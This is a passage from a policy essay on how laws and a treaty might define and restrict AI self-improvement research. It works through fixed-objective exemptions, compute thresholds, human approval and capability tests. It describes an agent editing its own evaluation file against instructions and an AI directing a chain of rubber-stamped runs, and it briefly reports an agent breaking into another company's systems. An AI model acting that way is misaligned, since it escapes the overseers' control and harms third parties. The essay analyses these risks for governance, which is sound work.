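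The loose version handles these cases better than the strict one. It excludes only the agent that rewrites its evaluator, while the strict version also excludes POET and perhaps OMNI. Neither version excludes AlphaEvolve.

A supporter of a ban could reply that harmless work still matters because its methods spread. Jeff Clune, for example, worked on MAP-Elites and POET before the Darwin Gödel Machine. Scher and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and mention "fast genetic algorithms" among the approaches the treaty might one day restrict. But this reply doesn't support the exemption, because the strict version would leave POET's walking robots open to restriction while exempting the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite themselves to improve their score on a fixed benchmark.

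### How much research would qualify

The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much research each side would gain or lose. They divide the field in almost the same place as the loose exemption does. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and nothing outside it stays fixed. They find nearly all the papers study the bounded kind.

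If so, the loose exemption would burden most researchers very little, but a ban on self-improvement would also cover very little. The survey's bounded category includes systems that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite the code around their models, and much automated AI research. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development.

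About a quarter of the papers, 318 in all, are about evaluators, but only some of this work would lose the exemption. The category includes both work on better judges, which people can then freeze and use, and work on judges that change alongside the systems they score. Only the second kind conflicts with a fixed objective.

Paper counts are a poor measure of danger, partly because a single unpublished project could matter more than a thousand published papers. Chen and colleagues point out that frontier laboratories publish only some of their work, so the most advanced work is the hardest to see. They also found their papers through keyword searches, one person checked the classification, and 74% of the papers date from 2026.

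The survey also sorts systems by who checks the changes. In most of the literature, an automatic test measures each improvement, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Loops that run without any human review are rare. According to the survey, the most consequential of these would be systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better". This suggests that a fixed evaluator and human review usually occur together in published work. If most of these systems have been fairly safe, the survey can't show whether the fixed evaluator or the human review is responsible.

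### Declaring a vague objective

A developer who wanted the exemption for an open-ended search could write "be interesting" in a prompt, choose a language model to apply it, and keep both the prompt and the model fixed. The search would then qualify under the loose version of the exemption, which counts a frozen judge as a fixed objective. This would hardly be evasion, since OMNI works in much the same way and Zhang and colleagues built it to answer a scientific question.

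Drafters could close this gap, but they would also exclude work they probably want to keep exempt. Accepting only formulas and test suites as objectives would exclude Rainbow Teaming, which relies on a judgement of harmfulness to find prompts that make a model misbehave. Requiring a known best score, so that the search has a stopping point, would exclude Karpathy's *autoresearch*, because nobody knows the lowest number of bits per byte that a five-minute training run can reach. Requiring that a result's score never depend on earlier results would bring back the strict version and its problems.

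Vagueness may also be the wrong thing to worry about. "Reduce the time it takes to train our next model" is a precise, measurable objective, and it describes a self-improvement loop much better than "be interesting" does. A score on a large set of AI research tasks would be just as precise. A search that raised such a score would be exempt under both versions, even though it would produce an AI system that was good at AI research.

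Dividing the work into short runs would be harder to detect. AlphaEvolve's users already change the evaluator between runs based on what they have learned. If an AI system drafted each new objective and an employee approved it with a click, every run would have a fixed objective set by a person, but the AI system would direct the series as a whole. The Infinity Machine came close to this in the three runs for which its agents wrote their own evaluators. Those runs fail the exemption only because no person set the objective, and an employee's click of approval might have been enough to qualify them. A law would need to define when one search ends and another begins, and specify how much thought a person must give to an objective to count as having set it.

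Agents can also break the rule without anyone intending it. If the agent in *autoresearch* ignored its instructions and edited the evaluation file overnight, the search would immediately stop being exempt, and its owner might not find out for hours. An inspector would therefore have to check the file permissions as well as the definition of the score.

The exemption could discourage developers from repairing a bad score. Suppose they noticed halfway through a run that their reviewer was too generous to AI-written papers, a fault that the Red Queen Gödel Machine's developers found in one of theirs. If they corrected it, the objective would no longer be one set before the search began. They could restart with a new score, but after using two weeks of computing time, they might prefer to keep the faulty score and the exemption.

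### Drawing the line at what the search improves

A law could instead base the exemption on what a search is meant to improve. Scher and colleagues take this approach in their article on research, and it sorts the six cases better. Robot gaits and obstacle courses count as application-specific, so MAP-Elites and POET are exempt, even if the program changes its own features or tasks. Fixing the objective is not enough to exempt work on general-purpose AI.

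It is unclear how this line applies to AlphaEvolve. The treaty would restrict training methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed for general-purpose AI, and the 1% saving from AlphaEvolve's faster training routine is not dramatic. But the treaty would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, without requiring the improvement to be dramatic. AlphaEvolve's simplification of a circuit in one of Google's AI chips might therefore be restricted while the training routine was not, although both came from the same system and the same kind of search.

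Purpose can also be hard to establish in advance. Mathematicians have reasons unrelated to AI to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, but much of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices. For such cases, the treaty has a technical body interpret and revise the categories, subject to a veto by the United States or China. This is more flexible than a fixed definition, but researchers could not always tell from the treaty's text whether their work was legal.

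### Requiring a person to approve each change

In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed another approach: no AI system should be able to improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule would cover AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whatever their objectives. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has settled what meaningful approval requires.

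Whether the exemption draws the line in the right place depends on what people have to approve. *autoresearch* tries about a hundred changes a night. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 17 hours to review them, and the next night's run would start before they finished. Approving the whole run is easy, but it is little more than deciding to start it.

Requiring approval for each new model is more practical, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, one possible rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Independent evaluators would also test models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Casar replied that only a ban would be enough. A waiting period would slow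 the loop from one model to the next without requiring anyone to classify the searches inside it, but it would not limit gains made during the wait through better tools and instructions around an existing model.

A rule about human involvement must also specify which systems it covers. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train others, with a guess that this would make people perhaps 20% safer. In a comment, Reynolds pointed out that most advanced process manufacturing already uses some form of closed-loop AI control, often with neural networks. A general rule would therefore cover factories that have nothing to do with AI research. Limiting the rule to AI that improves AI avoids this but brings back the problem of deciding what counts as an improvement.

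In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, suggest changing the goal of the research. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from forming ideas to running experiments. They expect this to be safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone. Their proposal is a research programme, not a legal test, but it would keep people involved for a reason other than compliance. This matters because approval more easily becomes a formality when the approver has no other part in the work.

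### Limiting computing power

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest of these lines to measure, and it does not affect small experiments. If each of the 700 experiments in Karpathy's two-day run used one H100, a widely used AI chip, at full speed for five minutes, the whole run would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftieth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Each of Enhanced POET's runs took 12 days on 750 processor cores. Even at a generous 100 billion operations per second for each core, that is less than a hundredth of the monitoring threshold.

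The treaty would enforce its limits through chips, which inspectors could count without judging objectives. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

But much of the self-improvement described in recent papers uses no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes only the code around its language model. The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, so this search would not count as one, however much computing power it used. The Sanders and Casar bill would temporarily forbid people to "modify" an advanced system, which may or may not cover changes to the code around the model.

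A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below the level at which monitoring begins. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as training. It also explains why they would worry about an AlphaEvolve or a Darwin Gödel Machine that used few chips, since such systems look for methods that need less computation.

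Some American bills use money as a rough proxy for computing power. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the government order the shutdown of certain AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if their operators offer them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill followed an incident in which an AI agent from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The incident began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. A self-improvement loop inside a laboratory could similarly fall outside a commercial threshold, because a company need not sell a model it uses for its own research.

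### Measuring what the AI can do

The last alternative is to measure how good AI systems are at AI research and apply restrictions once they pass some level. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at conducting AI research on their own. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would go further by having policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a project crossed one, incentives would push its computing power and staff towards safety research or wider use of existing AI.

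A line based on the ability to do AI research comes closest to what people fear. POET could continue even if its objective changed, because a walking robot cannot do AI research. A model that could design its own successor would face scrutiny even if every search it ran had a fixed score.

The difficulty is measurement, because models beat human experts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal* but trail researchers at judging proposals in *TASTE*. A threshold based on one test could therefore trigger restrictions long before one based on the other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Chen and colleagues reach a similar view from the research side, saying that the field's most neglected area is measurement good enough for governance.

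Measurement may also come too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the resulting system can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A test can show that a model can automate AI research only after the model exists, when its owner has a strong incentive to use it.
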